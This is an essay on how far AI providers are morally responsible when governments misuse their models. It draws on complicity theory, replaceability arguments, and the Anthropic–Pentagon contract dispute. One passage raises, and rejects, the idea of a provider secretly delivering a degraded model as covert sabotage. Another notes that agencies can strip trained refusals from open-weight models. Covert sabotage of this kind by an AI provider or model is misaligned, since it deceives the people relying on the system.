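Providers usually answer that the model has many good uses and that the agency freely chose a bad one. Both points are true of nearly any product, including some that plainly should not be sold to certain customers, so they don't excuse the provider on their own.

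### What makes a contributor complicit

Chiara Lepora, of Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin set a low threshold for complicity in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). Contributors are complicit if they act voluntarily and know, or are culpably ignorant, that they are contributing to what someone else does and that it is wrong. They need not want the wrong to happen. If you give Sam a match knowing that he will use it to kill someone, you are complicit even if you intended only to give Sam a match. Being complicit in this sense means only that you have to answer for your contribution, and you may have a good answer.

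How much blame follows depends on four things, which the online essay *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* arranges in a formula:

blame = (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *S*)

*R* is the contributor's responsibility for the act, *B* is the badness of the wrong, *C* is the size of the contribution, and *S* is how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A provider that only wants its fee has an *S* of zero, but the first term can still give it plenty of blame. If *R* is zero, as for a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint, there is no blame. A provider that supplied a model only because the government had invoked the Defense Production Act would have part of that excuse, and one that gave in for fear of losing revenue would have much less of it. The essay treats engineers as complicit if they help build an oppressive system under threat of dismissal.

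The size of the contribution depends partly on what Lepora and Goodin call centrality. They consider all the ways the wrong might come about, weight each by its probability, and work out the share in which the contribution is necessary. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the agency would run its search on this provider's model, a 30 per cent chance that it would use a rival's, and a 20 per cent chance that it would build its own tool. The provider's centrality is then 0.5. On this account, the argument that someone else will sell the capability reduces a provider's blame but does not remove it.

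A contribution also matters less if people must still make many other choices before the wrong occurs, and more if nobody can reverse it. These considerations conflict when the model runs on a closed government network. A contractor has to connect the model to the databases, a lawyer has to approve the search and an official has to order it. Those choices put the provider at some distance from the wrong, but the provider cannot take back the installed copy.

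Past some point, a contributor to a wrong is no longer merely complicit. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a summary of their book, Lepora and Goodin write that people who cooperate in a wrong are joint wrongdoers and bear full responsibility for it. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* contrasts a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm, and so contributes to later abuses, with consultants who install a biometric database so that a regime can track innocent people. A provider that sells access is in roughly the researcher's position, but one that also sends engineers to tune the model for tracking those people is in the consultants' position.

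Christopher Kutz, by contrast, thinks people can be accountable for a harm even when their own contribution makes no difference to it. Hundreds of planes bombed Dresden in 1945, so the firestorm would probably have been much the same with one plane fewer. In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of his book *Complicity* (2000), Kutz still holds each airman accountable for the whole raid, because each intentionally took part in it. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, quotes his principle that participants are accountable "independently of the actual difference" they make.

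Lepora and Goodin also blame the bombers, but they still tie blame to causation. On their view, a back-up assassin contributes to a murder because her shot would have mattered if the first gun had jammed. An act that makes no difference to an outcome can probably also be one of its causes. If four marksmen hit a prisoner in the heart at the same moment, he would still have died if any one of them had not fired, yet it would be odd to conclude that none of them killed him.

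Under Kutz's principle, being replaceable does not reduce a participant's responsibility. The principle applies only to participants, though, and an AI provider that sells access at arm's length may not be one. Lepora and Goodin give the example of someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door, and so contributes to the troop's project without joining it. Kutz's principle gives no reason to blame a seller in that position, but it doesn't show that the seller is blameless either, and Lepora and Goodin would ask what the seller knew.

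### The generality defence

In *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, Grimmelmann and Widder examine the argument that a provider isn't responsible for harmful uses of a technology because the technology also has other uses. They find this appeal to generality intuitive at first but puzzling on reflection, since it isn't obvious why the other uses should override the fact that some are harmful. They identify six factors that explain when the appeal is persuasive, and use them to analyse generative AI. On their account, then, calling a model "general-purpose" doesn't settle whether its provider can disclaim responsibility for the harm.

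Nobody blames a shop for selling a kitchen knife to an ordinary customer who later stabs someone. But if a customer tells the shopkeeper that he is about to stab his brother, the knife's other uses hardly excuse the sale. This suggests that a product's generality excuses its seller only indirectly. With most general tools, the seller cannot tell which buyers will do harm, cannot remove the harmful use without spoiling the product, and would have to turn away many innocent people to stop a few guilty ones. The excuse is weaker when these conditions don't hold.

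Providers can reasonably claim that they cannot foresee what buyers will do. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that many uses of a general model are hard or impossible to foresee, and that specific outcomes may be unforeseeable even when the broad area of use is predictable. But *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) holds developers responsible, at least initially, for every reasonably foreseeable use, including military use of civilian AI, whether or not they wanted it.

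These positions differ less than they seem to, because a provider that cannot foresee most uses may foresee a few of them very well. Anthropic foresaw two clearly enough to negotiate over them for months. A provider that publishes a list of forbidden uses cannot claim that it didn't foresee them, and it would find it hard to claim that it didn't know they were wrong.

Providers have a stronger argument when they say that they cannot build a harmless general model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out that a toaster cannot design a bioweapon, but it also cannot do much besides make toast. The computer scientist Ed Felten calls the hope of avoiding this trade-off the "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer". This is a good reply to the claim that the provider should have made misuse impossible. But if a provider cannot make a model safe for every buyer to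 use, its choice of buyers matters more.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares AI providers to phone companies, which victims of telephone fraud cannot sue. It argues that liability is a poor way to govern the misuse of a technology that so much else depends on, and that lawsuits could harm American AI development. Even if that is right, it doesn't settle whether providers are morally responsible, because a society can have good reasons to stop victims from suing a company that behaved badly. The comparison also fits some sales better than others, since a phone company connects everyone's calls on standard terms, while an AI provider may spend months negotiating with one ministry.

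The other half of the defence is that the buyer chooses freely. This makes the buyer responsible, but Sam's free choice to kill does not clear the person who knowingly gave him the match. The defence is more convincing when the buyer has changed the product. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* notes that later users can reshape a general model, and that the EU's AI Act treats a deployer as a provider if it substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose. Responsibility therefore shifts towards an agency that retrains a model to profile people, but the provider's defence is weaker if the agency only had to type a different question.

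### An anonymous customer among millions

Suppose ten million people use a model through a public website and one in 100,000 uses it to stalk or defraud somebody. The provider can be practically certain that it is helping about a hundred wrongdoers, though it could not name any of them.

The provider probably does cross Lepora and Goodin's threshold here, since it knows that its actions could contribute to wrongs. But it has a good answer, because it could not refuse the hundred without refusing the ten million. The generality defence is strongest for this kind of buyer. Kutz's principle gives even less reason to hold the provider responsible, since the provider shares no project with a stalker it has never heard of.

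The hundred victims still count, however many satisfied customers the provider has. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, warns against taking comfort from small percentages. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of its active users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which Hilbert calculates to be 630,000 people for ChatGPT alone. That figure concerns harm to users rather than misuse, but in both cases a small percentage of a large user base can be many people. If a filter that delays everyone by a second would stop half of the hundred wrongdoers, the provider cannot cite its innocent customers as a reason for leaving it out.

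### A buyer that announces the forbidden use

Suppose the agency tells the provider, before signing, that it will search everyone's records. It may say so openly because it considers the search lawful and right. Its openness gives courts and voters a chance to object, which may reduce the harm. But the provider now knows what it is contributing to, and if it believes the search is gravely wrong, it meets every condition for complicity.

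The model's other uses no longer excuse the provider, though they might justify the sale. The same contract might also help the agency find people stranded by floods. Lepora and Goodin accept that contributing to a wrong can be right on balance, but they think the contributor should admit its part and not claim innocence because it meant well. They are thinking of cases like an aid group that can feed refugees only by letting a warlord take some of the food. An AI provider rarely has so strong a justification, because it can offer to supply the model for the flood work alone.

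That offer is useless if the agency says it will run the search regardless of the contract. The provider then has to accept or refuse both uses together. If it objects only to the damage the search might do, it can weigh that damage against the lives saved in floods. But if it believes no benefit could make the search legitimate, it has to refuse.

### A buyer that denies any plan but will not rule it out

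The Pentagon was a more difficult buyer to judge. It said it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance, but it would not accept a contract that ruled out such surveillance. Anthropic had to decide how to interpret that refusal, and reasonable arguments support each of the obvious interpretations.

One argument is that the Pentagon's refusal to accept the restrictions gives the provider notice of what the buyer intends. A promise not to do something is easy to make if you never plan to do it, and officials do not usually spend months fighting for an option they consider worthless. The Pentagon had also accepted the same restrictions in 2025, so its refusal was a change of position. Even if officials sincerely deny planning the restricted uses, they speak only for their own plans, which can change during the contract.

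The other answer is that the buyer is only protecting its discretion. A house guest who refuses to sign a promise not to steal is probably offended, not planning a theft. A ministry may think that suppliers should not write such clauses, or fear that a vague one will prohibit legitimate work. It may also want to keep its plans secret. If it ruled out every use it had no plans for, its refusal to rule out the others would reveal its plans. The safest policy is therefore to rule out nothing, and intelligence agencies neither confirm nor deny claims about their activities for the same reason. Hegseth's memorandum required "any lawful use" language in every AI contract, and because that rule applies to every supplier, it is little evidence of plans for any particular use.

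The argument from secrecy is weaker than usual in the Pentagon's case, because the Pentagon had already publicly denied this particular plan. But the argument from notice also has a weakness, because agencies that plan the forbidden use and expect to break an unenforceable promise will mostly sign the clause. Suppose that 5 per cent of agencies plan the forbidden use, and that 30 per cent of the others refuse the clause. If 90 per cent of the planners refuse it, a refusal raises the probability that an agency plans the use from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent. If only 20 per cent of the planners refuse, a refusal lowers that probability to about 3 per cent.

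A buyer's insistence on an open licence is weak evidence that it has a plan, but much stronger evidence that it wants to be free to form one. Even if the buyer has no plan yet, the provider knows of the risk. Lepora and Goodin judge contributions by what people could reasonably expect when they acted, so a provider that sells on open terms is responsible for taking that risk, even if it never learns what happened.

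How bad a 14 per cent chance of the search is depends on why the provider objects to it. In the earlier example, the search carried an expected harm of 10, so the expected harm of the sale is 1.4, while ordinary use is worth 10 to the agency. A provider that worries only about the damage could reasonably sell at those odds. One that considers the search itself wrong would be accepting a one-in-seven chance of taking part in it, and the value of ordinary use would not make up for that. Some risk is unavoidable, but one in seven seems high for something the provider says it would never do.

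A provider can learn more about a buyer's motives by changing what it asks for. It could offer a narrower clause with exceptions for the buyer's legitimate work, or ask only that the head of the agency personally approve any such search and report it to the legislature. The second request leaves the decision entirely with the government, so if the buyer rejects even that, it is harder to believe that it only wants to protect its discretion.

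The provider also has to consider whether its own account of the sale is believable. Pauer-Studer discusses Kutz's example of Miriam, a pacifist who does university research on technology that the Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. Miriam says that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that nobody doing her work could sustain this belief psychologically. Pauer-Studer objects that some people deceive themselves very comfortably, and asks instead whether the person's description is coherent with the practice they are engaged in.

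Her test is about people inside organisations, but it suits a company better than Kutz's because it doesn't require the company to have a psychology. "We only supply a general model" is a coherent description of selling a standard product to an agency that summarises contracts. The description is much less coherent if the provider's engineers have spent a year fitting the model to an intelligence platform. A provider can apply the same test to the buyer's denial. If an agency says it has no plan to profile the population but is buying location records on millions of people and linking them to names, it would need to explain how the denial fits what it is doing.

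### What a provider owes short of refusal

A provider should ask what a buyer plans to do with the capability before selling it. Lepora and Goodin argue that a contributor's ignorance is culpable when the contributor could have discovered the facts and should have spent the time and effort to do so. That effort should grow with the stakes, so a provider should examine a defence ministry's plans far more closely than those of a customer with a low-stakes use. Deliberately avoiding the answer is no excuse. Even in criminal law, prosecutors can sometimes establish a guilty mind by showing wilful blindness, as Just Security notes.

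A provider may reply that it cannot know what happens on a classified network. Lepora and Goodin accept that nobody can be expected to know what they could not have known. But the provider chose to sell into a network it cannot see, and it could have asked about data, approvals and oversight before signing. Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance, so in principle the Pentagon could have shared some classified answers. Asking later can hurt the provider. The Pentagon cited one of Anthropic's later questions as evidence of hostility.

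The provider also owes buyers warnings about its model's weaknesses, because it usually knows them better than they do. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain in which developers know how their models fail but not how they will be used, while users know the use but may not know the failures. If an agency learns that the model wrongly matches one name in fifty, it may add a human check. But a warning does little to stop an agency that causes harm knowingly.

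When the model runs on the provider's own computers, the provider can detect some of the uses it has prohibited, and it should look for them. If it finds a grave violation, it should stop contributing. It cannot remove a copy installed on a closed network, but it can refuse to supply the next version. Supplying each new version is a new contribution, which the provider makes knowing whatever it has learned since the last one. Refusing an update also avoids the danger of switching off a tool that soldiers are using.

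*Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* suggests that steps like these might absolve a developer of its initial responsibility. That seems right if the steps make the wrong unlikely and the provider has no sign that they have failed. But the suggestion is too generous to a provider that takes every step, learns that the agency is searching the records anyway, and still delivers the next version on schedule.

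### A use policy that the provider cannot enforce

A clause that the provider can neither monitor nor enforce, like Anthropic's two restrictions, lessens its responsibility only if it changes what the buyer is likely to do. If officials generally keep their contracts, the clause may halve the chance of the search, and with it the provider's expected contribution. If the provider is sure that officials will ignore the clause, including it doesn't lessen the provider's responsibility, and it also proves that the provider saw the danger.

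A broken promise moves some blame to the buyer, because a buyer that lies to a provider causes the provider's ignorance. But this reduces the provider's blame only if it had reason to believe the promise. A provider that sells to an agency with a record of breaking such promises has a weak excuse if it later says it was deceived, because it could have foreseen the breach.

How the provider uses the clause also matters. A provider that tells the public its policy forbids surveillance, while knowing that it could never detect any, misleads people who might otherwise have demanded better safeguards. A provider that treats the clause as a substitute for asking questions may do more harm than one that has no clause but asks. Anthropic behaved better, because it lost a great deal of business over the restrictions and was not using them to win a sale. The lost business is good evidence that Anthropic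 was sincere, but it did not make the clause any easier to enforce.

Providers can also train a model to refuse the forbidden use, then cite the refusals in their defence. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, criticises the belief that a system is safe because its developers have installed a conscience in the model. On this view, a model's judgement comes from the people who produced its data, ranked its answers and wrote its principles, so people are responsible when it fails. Like the clause, the refusals deserve credit for the wrongs they are likely to prevent, but they do not allow the provider to shift blame to the model.

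### Dividing responsibility along the supply chain

Several proposals from 2026 would divide responsibility among everyone involved in an AI system. Hilbert would base each actor's share on how specific its intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. He describes five layers of human decisions: choosing what the model learns to pursue, training it, deploying it, prompting it, and watching for harm afterwards.

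In the agency's case, the official who asks for a list of everyone fitting a description has the most specific intention, followed by the contractor that connected the model to the tax and travel records. The provider intended only that the model be good at reading files, which suggests a small share of responsibility. But if it had listed this kind of search among its forbidden uses, the harm was highly foreseeable, which suggests a larger share. Hilbert acknowledges that existing law doesn't settle how to divide responsibility when many parties build one system.

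Reed and colleagues would hold the user primarily responsible, and other parties responsible according to their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. Singhal similarly would hold people to account according to their "knowledge, authority, and ability to intervene". Reed and colleagues are mainly concerned with autonomous AI that does something its user did not want. Deliberate misuse is simpler in one respect, because the buyer knows what it is doing. If the model runs on a closed network, the provider can prevent harm almost only before delivery, through what it trains the model to do and whom it agrees to supply.

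Dividing responsibility like this makes sense for compensation, where the shares have to add up to the whole loss, but not for blame. Lepora and Goodin base each person's blame on the wrong and that person's own part in it, not on how much blame the others deserve. If one man threatens to kill another man's wife unless he shoots a woman, the shooter does the worse thing, but the man who threatened him is more to blame. So if a provider knowingly helped with the search, neither it nor the officials can reduce their own blame by pointing to what the other did.

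The contractor between the provider and the agency may be more responsible than the provider. It sees which databases the agency connects and what the agency asks it to build, so it often knows about a forbidden use long before the provider could. It also tends to attract less attention, because the model is better known.

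## Does refusing to sell prevent the use?

A provider that refuses to sell to an agency that wants to search people's records takes no part in the search, but those people are better off only if the agency can't get the same capability elsewhere. If a rival supplies it, the search goes ahead and the first provider has lost a customer. Weapons scientists and arms exporters used this replaceability argument long before AI companies did.

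### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism for and against*, imagines a chemist called George who has poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the post will go to a man with no such scruples who will probably work faster. George's refusal would therefore leave his family poor, and the weapons may arrive sooner.

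Utilitarians, who judge an act by how much happiness it produces overall, would apparently tell George to take the job. Williams thinks they would be wrong, because each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. He suggests that George's opposition to these weapons may be a commitment he has built his life around, and he calls it "an attack on his integrity" to demand that George drop that commitment because somebody else's plans have changed the calculation.

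Integrity can justify a refusal that prevents nothing, and this may matter a great deal to an engineer who would have to build the agency's system, but such a refusal doesn't help the people in the records. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, accepts Williams's verdict on George but argues that some commitments rest on a mistake. A climate campaigner may recoil from working for an oil company only because such work usually harms the climate. If she could do more for the climate by taking the job and donating much of her salary, MacAskill thinks integrity requires her to revise the commitment. By the same reasoning, an engineer who opposes mass surveillance because it harms people should want to know whether refusing protects them, though the answer wouldn't matter to an engineer who thinks it wrong to take part at all.

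Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, points out that the weapons scientist's excuse, that someone else will take the job if he doesn't, would also cover a hired killer. Yet Glover judges acts by their total consequences, and on that basis he finds the excuse hard to refute. In his view, if refusing makes the outcome worse, people who refuse in order to stay morally pure are putting their own virtue ahead of other people's interests.

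Glover's better answer is that refusing usually changes something. The scientist can do useful research instead, make weapons work less respectable among colleagues, and campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. He admits that these side effects may be too small to matter if the scientist is obscure and has a large family to feed. A leading AI company is well known, so its refusal should have larger side effects than George's.

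### When every supplier has the same excuse

*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, defends the excuse that refusing makes no difference, provided others are certain to cause the harm anyway. It argues that the fault is then theirs and that trying to cooperate with them is delusional. That seems right if the certainty is real, but two AI providers can easily use each other as the excuse. If each sells only because the other would, both excuses are true, and the buyer gets its model from firms that would have preferred to refuse.

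Glover's best-known example concerns contributions that seem too small to count. A hundred bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is still responsible for a hundredth of the harm, or one whole lunch. He calls this rule the principle of divisibility, according to Pomona College's course notes *Making No Difference* (2021).

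The principle applies when each contribution adds to the harm. If five providers each ran a fifth of the agency's search, each would be responsible for a fifth of the harm. But an agency usually needs only one capable model. This makes the case more like an election, which Glover treats separately because a vote for a candidate who would win anyway doesn't change the result. Refusals by several providers can still have a combined effect. Nefsky's *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023) describes the general problem, in which enough people could prevent a harm by making the same choice, though no one person's choice seems to make a difference.

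### How much harm a refusal prevents

A simple formula puts numbers on this:

harm prevented = *H*(1 − *rk*)

If the provider refuses to sell, the expected harm is *H* × *r* × *k*, where *H* is the expected harm if it sells, *r* is the chance that a rival steps in, and *k* is the share of the capability that the rival supplies. In the earlier example, *H* is 10. If *r* is 0.9 and *k* is 0.8, the expected harm after a refusal is 10 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 7.2, so the refusal prevents 2.8.

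In the earlier example, a provider that earned nothing by refusing an unrestricted contract worth 5 refused it once its share *s* of the harm exceeded 0.5. If the provider cares about the harm no matter who causes it, refusing now spares it only 2.8*s*. That is less than 5 even when *s* is 1, so it would sell even if it cared about the victims as much as they care about themselves. Lawsuits and bad publicity are different because a provider that refuses mostly escapes them, even if a rival causes the same harm.

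Under the formula, each additional refusal prevents more harm than the one before. Suppose four rivals would each independently step in with probability 0.44, which makes the chance that at least one does about 0.9. If one of the four also refuses, the total harm prevented rises from 2.8 to 3.4. It rises to 4.5 if two refuse, 6.5 if three do, and the full 10 if all four do. The last refusal adds 3.5 and the first only about 0.6, so the first rival to refuse prevents the least additional harm, at least if no others follow.

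The value of *k* depends on the use. A model with 80 per cent of the capability may be good enough to search everyone's records. It would then cause just as much harm, so *k* would effectively be 1 and refusing would reduce the expected harm by only 1. For some uses *k* could even exceed 1, because a less accurate model might flag more innocent people, or a less scrupulous supplier might help the agency more eagerly, as George's replacement would have done. With *k* at 1.2, refusing adds 0.8 to the expected harm.

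Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference*, criticises simple calculations of this kind because they stop at the first replacement, ignoring the chain of replacements that follows. A rival that takes over the agency's contract may have to move engineers away from other customers, who then look for another supplier and may choose the provider that refused.

### Delay, price, example and influence

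Finding a replacement takes time. If the harm builds up evenly over a two-year contract and a rival needs six months to install its model, the expected harm after a refusal falls from 7.2 to 5.4, and the refusal prevents 4.6. The agency's ordinary work also stops for those six months, which could be serious if that work includes finding people stranded by floods.

A refusal can also raise the price of unrestricted terms. If that price rises to more than 4 above the price of restricted terms, the forbidden use is no longer worth buying. But one refusal will rarely raise the price that much while several rivals compete for the contract.

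The effect of a refusal as an example to other firms is harder to estimate. Williams was sceptical of arguments from precedent. He reasoned that if an act is best in one person's situation, it is also best for anyone in the same situation, so it can set a bad precedent only for people who confuse their situation with a different one. He also noticed that people accept very shaky predictions about remote effects when the predictions support the respectable answer. Anyone who assumes that one firm's refusal will inspire the rest may be making this mistake.

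Still, a refusal can influence even rivals who understand their situation, because it changes the risks they face. A firm may fear losing the whole market if it refuses alone, but if another firm has already refused, the two share that risk. A refusal can also make rivals more likely to sell, if they see the buyer punish the first firm that refuses.

A provider that leaves also gives up whatever influence it had. MacAskill's example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis. Schindler deliberately ran them less efficiently than a replacement would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. An AI provider could not honourably do the same to a democratic government's army. If it secretly delivered a worse model, it would be the saboteur the Pentagon said it feared, and soldiers could die as a result. It can only use its influence openly, through its contract, its safeguards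 and the staff it sends.

### What the rivals signed

Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* reports that by February 2026 OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to loosen their safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems, but their models were not yet running on its classified networks. That soon changed. *All Lawful Use*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that a few hours after the government moved against Anthropic, Hegseth and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement in principle.

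OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes part of the contract, which allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". The contract also bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own, but only where the law or Pentagon rules require human control. Since Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike, this clause adds little to those rules. OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model. It keeps the model in the cloud, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need one on the device itself. It also runs its own safety filters and has security-cleared engineers working with the government.

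The original surveillance clause prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left it unclear whether the clause covered purchased data. After widespread criticism, Altman announced stricter terms, which OpenAI published on 2 March. They prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring of U.S. persons or nationals", including with commercially acquired data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

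On a natural reading, the new wording covers the profiles of ten million people in the earlier example, and it comes close to the terms the Pentagon had refused Anthropic. But it begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it prohibits only what the law already prohibits. OpenAI says the contract locks in the surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, but in the published wording, only a sentence about testing weapons gives the date of the directive it relies on. According to The Intercept (2026), OpenAI's muddled messaging that week only raised more questions about how far the company would go along with the government.

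Google followed in late April with an agreement that, The Next Web reports, allows the Pentagon to use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, quotes the agreement as saying that the technology "should not be used for" mass surveillance at home, or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, reads the contract as also obliging Google to remove safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. He thought OpenAI's contract offered more protection, but cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of it.

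According to Nolan, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar "lawful use" terms. A buyer with several suppliers can give each task to whichever one restricts it least, so OpenAI's stricter surveillance clause protects Americans only if the Pentagon cannot run the same search on Gemini or xAI's Grok. For a forbidden use, *k* therefore depends on the most permissive supplier that has the capability.

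Employees at both OpenAI and Google protested, with different results. At OpenAI, at least one senior employee resigned and customers boycotted ChatGPT, and Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic". At Google, more than 580 employees signed a letter against the agreement the day before the company confirmed it. About a thousand eventually signed, but Google kept the contract. A similar protest in 2018 had led Google to give up Project Maven, then a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs have since weakened the staff's position, and that Google shut down many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise.

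The amendment to OpenAI's contract is the best evidence that Anthropic's refusal had some effect on surveillance. Critics could compare the two companies' terms within days, and OpenAI had to respond. By late April attention had shifted, and Google kept its weaker terms. Nolan also reports that Google could cite the legal and business risks of refusing "any lawful purpose" language, which the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic had made obvious.

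The Next Web reports that in February Google quietly left a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review. Declining to build a particular weapon is easier than controlling a general capability, because the weapon's use is clear from the start. But the refusal may achieve little if the Pentagon can use Gemini for some of the same work on a classified network.

### How far the Pentagon replaced Claude

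The Pentagon found willing suppliers within hours, but it took about seven months to stop using Claude. In June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reports that it added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, where Gemini was already available, on 31 August. The Korean news site iNews24 (2026), summarising a BBC report, says that the Pentagon missed its end-of-August target for ending its use of Claude because the model was part of several systems. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools and moved to other models by early October.

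These months of delay probably prevented very little, because the Pentagon kept using Claude while it tested alternatives. A provider that refuses new terms can't do much to interrupt use if the buyer already has a working copy.

It is less clear how good the replacements are. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael as saying that users of Palantir's Maven platform liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told CBS the change had not hampered operations. Both men had good reason to want the switch to look easy.

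Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed restrictions on those systems, which did not allow staff to build AI agents or connect the model to their email. Claude might have done little better under the same restrictions, so the difference may not mean that *k* is very low.

If *r* was 1 and *k* had reached 0.95 by October, Anthropic's refusal would prevent only 0.5 of an expected harm of 10. The 0.95 is a guess based on ordinary work, since there is no public evidence that the Pentagon has put any of these models to either forbidden use. If the Pentagon never intended to, *H* was small from the start and a refusal could prevent little.

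The dispute also made the next refusal less effective. Michael told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of Anthropic, because the leading supplier might fall behind. The Pentagon now sensibly uses several, so if OpenAI ever withdraws over its own limits, its rivals will already be running on the Pentagon's systems. New firms are also entering. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, reports that generals and investors began calling small defence AI companies after Anthropic's removal.

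### Models that nobody can withhold

If a developer has published a capable model's weights, the agency does not need a supplier's consent to use it. For any use the model can handle, *r* is close to 1 and only *k* is uncertain. Jared James Grogan's *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that this is an advantage for governments, because a state holding the weights does not depend on any vendor's policies or finances.

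Grogan also claims that open models have matched commercial ones for most tasks. That is probably too strong, since the best open models have tended to trail the best closed ones by some months. But many forbidden uses don't need the best model. Compiling profiles from location and shopping records is tedious work that a model from last year may do well enough. If only the newest models can plan a particular cyberattack, refusal by the few leading firms may still do a lot to prevent it.

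Refusing to sell also prevents less harm as open models improve. If the best open model provides 60% of the capability a buyer needs today, refusing prevents 4 of the 10 units of expected harm. If it provides 90% a year later, refusing prevents only 1. The year's delay could still be worthwhile if legislators used it to pass a law.

Substitution has practical limits. The agency still needs computers, engineers and access to the records. Grogan notes that the leading open reasoning models come mostly from China, which a defence ministry may reasonably distrust, though Meta and OpenAI have released open models too. If the agency does switch to an open model, it can remove trained refusals and need not report to anyone outside the government. A provider's refusal may therefore push the agency towards the arrangement with the fewest limits.

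### Drug makers and American executions

Drug makers have tried to keep their products out of American executions since 2011. That year, the only US manufacturer of sodium thiopental, the anaesthetic most states used, stopped making it. States turned to pentobarbital, which the Danish company Lundbeck sold mainly for severe epilepsy. In July 2011 Lundbeck limited distribution to a single channel that excluded prisons in states carrying out lethal injections, and it required other customers to promise not to resell the drug. In May 2016 Pfizer imposed similar controls on seven drugs, which closed the last open-market source of federally approved drugs for executions.

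The states looked for substitutes. Texas and Missouri bought pentobarbital from compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order, and several legislatures passed laws that kept suppliers' names secret. Other states used midazolam, a sedative. Clayton Lockett died 43 minutes after Oklahoma began executing him with it in 2014. Alabama later turned to nitrogen gas, which it first used in 2024.

Executions fell from 43 in 2011 to 20 in 2016, partly because of fewer death sentences and more litigation, but rose above 40 again in 2025. The refusals caused long delays in some places. South Carolina, whose drugs had expired, executed nobody between 2011 and 2024, when it resumed after passing a secrecy law. Drug prices also rose, and Indiana has spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on pentobarbital.

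So broad refusals can delay a lawful use for years in some places, even when they don't end it. They can also make the use worse for the people they were meant to protect, as Lockett's death suggests. Supporters of the death penalty have a complaint much like the Pentagon's. At a 2015 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Samuel Alito asked whether judges should tolerate what amounted to a "guerrilla war against the death penalty" when opponents could try to persuade legislatures to abolish it.

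The drug makers had several advantages over an AI provider. Their drugs expire, so states had to keep buying, while an installed model keeps working. They could refuse prisons and still supply hospitals, whereas an agency can use the same copy of a model for both forbidden and ordinary work. More than 20 companies eventually restricted sales, and the European Union supported them with export controls from late 2011. Anthropic refused alone, and its own government opposed it.

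### Polaroid in South Africa

In October 1970 Caroline Hunter, a chemist at the American camera company Polaroid, and her colleague Ken Williams discovered that South Africa was using Polaroid's instant photographs in passbooks, the identity documents that controlled where black people could live and work. They organised a protest and called for a boycott. Polaroid fired Hunter in 1971.

In January 1971 Polaroid announced what it called an experiment. It would stop selling to the South African government but continue its other business there through a local distributor, which would raise black employees' pay and train them for better jobs. In November 1977 the *Boston Globe* reported that the distributor had kept supplying the government and hidden the sales by billing them through a Johannesburg pharmacy. A former employee of the distributor provided the evidence. Polaroid then ended the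 arrangement and left the country.

Polaroid's partial refusal failed because the company could not see what an intermediary did with its products. AI providers have the same problem when they sell through contractors. Polaroid's complete withdrawal did not end South Africa's passbooks either. Photographers could still make the pictures with ordinary film, though more slowly, and the pass laws lasted until 1986.

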